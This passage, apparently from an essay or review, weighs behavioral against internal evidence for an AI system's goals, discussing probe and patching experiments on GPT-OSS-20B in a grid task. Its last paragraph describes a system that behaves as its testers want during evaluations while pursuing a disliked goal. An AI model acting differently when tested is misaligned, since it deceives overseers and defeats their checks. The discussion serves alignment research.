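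The causal evidence is the weakest. The researchers altered the model's activations to match a grid in which the goal or the model was in a different place, then checked whether its moves changed. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the map or just before the answer. So finding a map in the activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

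### Replies for behavioral measures

Arghal and colleagues conclude that characterizing a system's goals requires looking inside it. They cite Bellot and colleagues for limits on inferring goals, but this goes a step beyond what the theorem covers. Someone who prefers behavioral measures could reply in several ways.

The limits apply mainly to observers who only watch. An observer who can design the environments may learn much more, and Arghal and colleagues grant that such experiments can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including that the agent sees everything relevant and always chooses the best action. A language model is unlikely to meet these conditions. In the medical example, though, the doctors need only give the second drug to a few patients and see what the AI prescribes.

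Behavior may also reveal an agent's beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that one can extract the model from its policy. This doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues, who start from a record of what an agent has done, because a policy covers what the agent would do in every situation and for every goal. The result suggests that one could recover an agent's model from its choices on enough well-chosen tasks, without examining its activations.

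Internal evidence needs interpretation too. A probe detects what researchers trained it to detect, such as "wall" or "goal", and would give unreliable results on a system that divides the world differently. Xu and Rivera trained programs to recognize goal-directedness from a network's activations, using networks that had learned from sparse rewards as examples of it. Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers who interpret activations still have to decide which goal they represent, and at what level of detail. The most surprising finding about GPT-OSS-20B, its attraction to a useless key, came from watching it move.

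These replies work best for systems that behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that a system with a goal its testers dislike might do what they want during the test because that serves the goal. Observers would usually run another experiment, but the system would also respond to being tested again. Experimenters can hide the signs of a test or plant false ones, but if the system recognizes every test they can devise, its recorded behavior will match that of a system that shares their aims.
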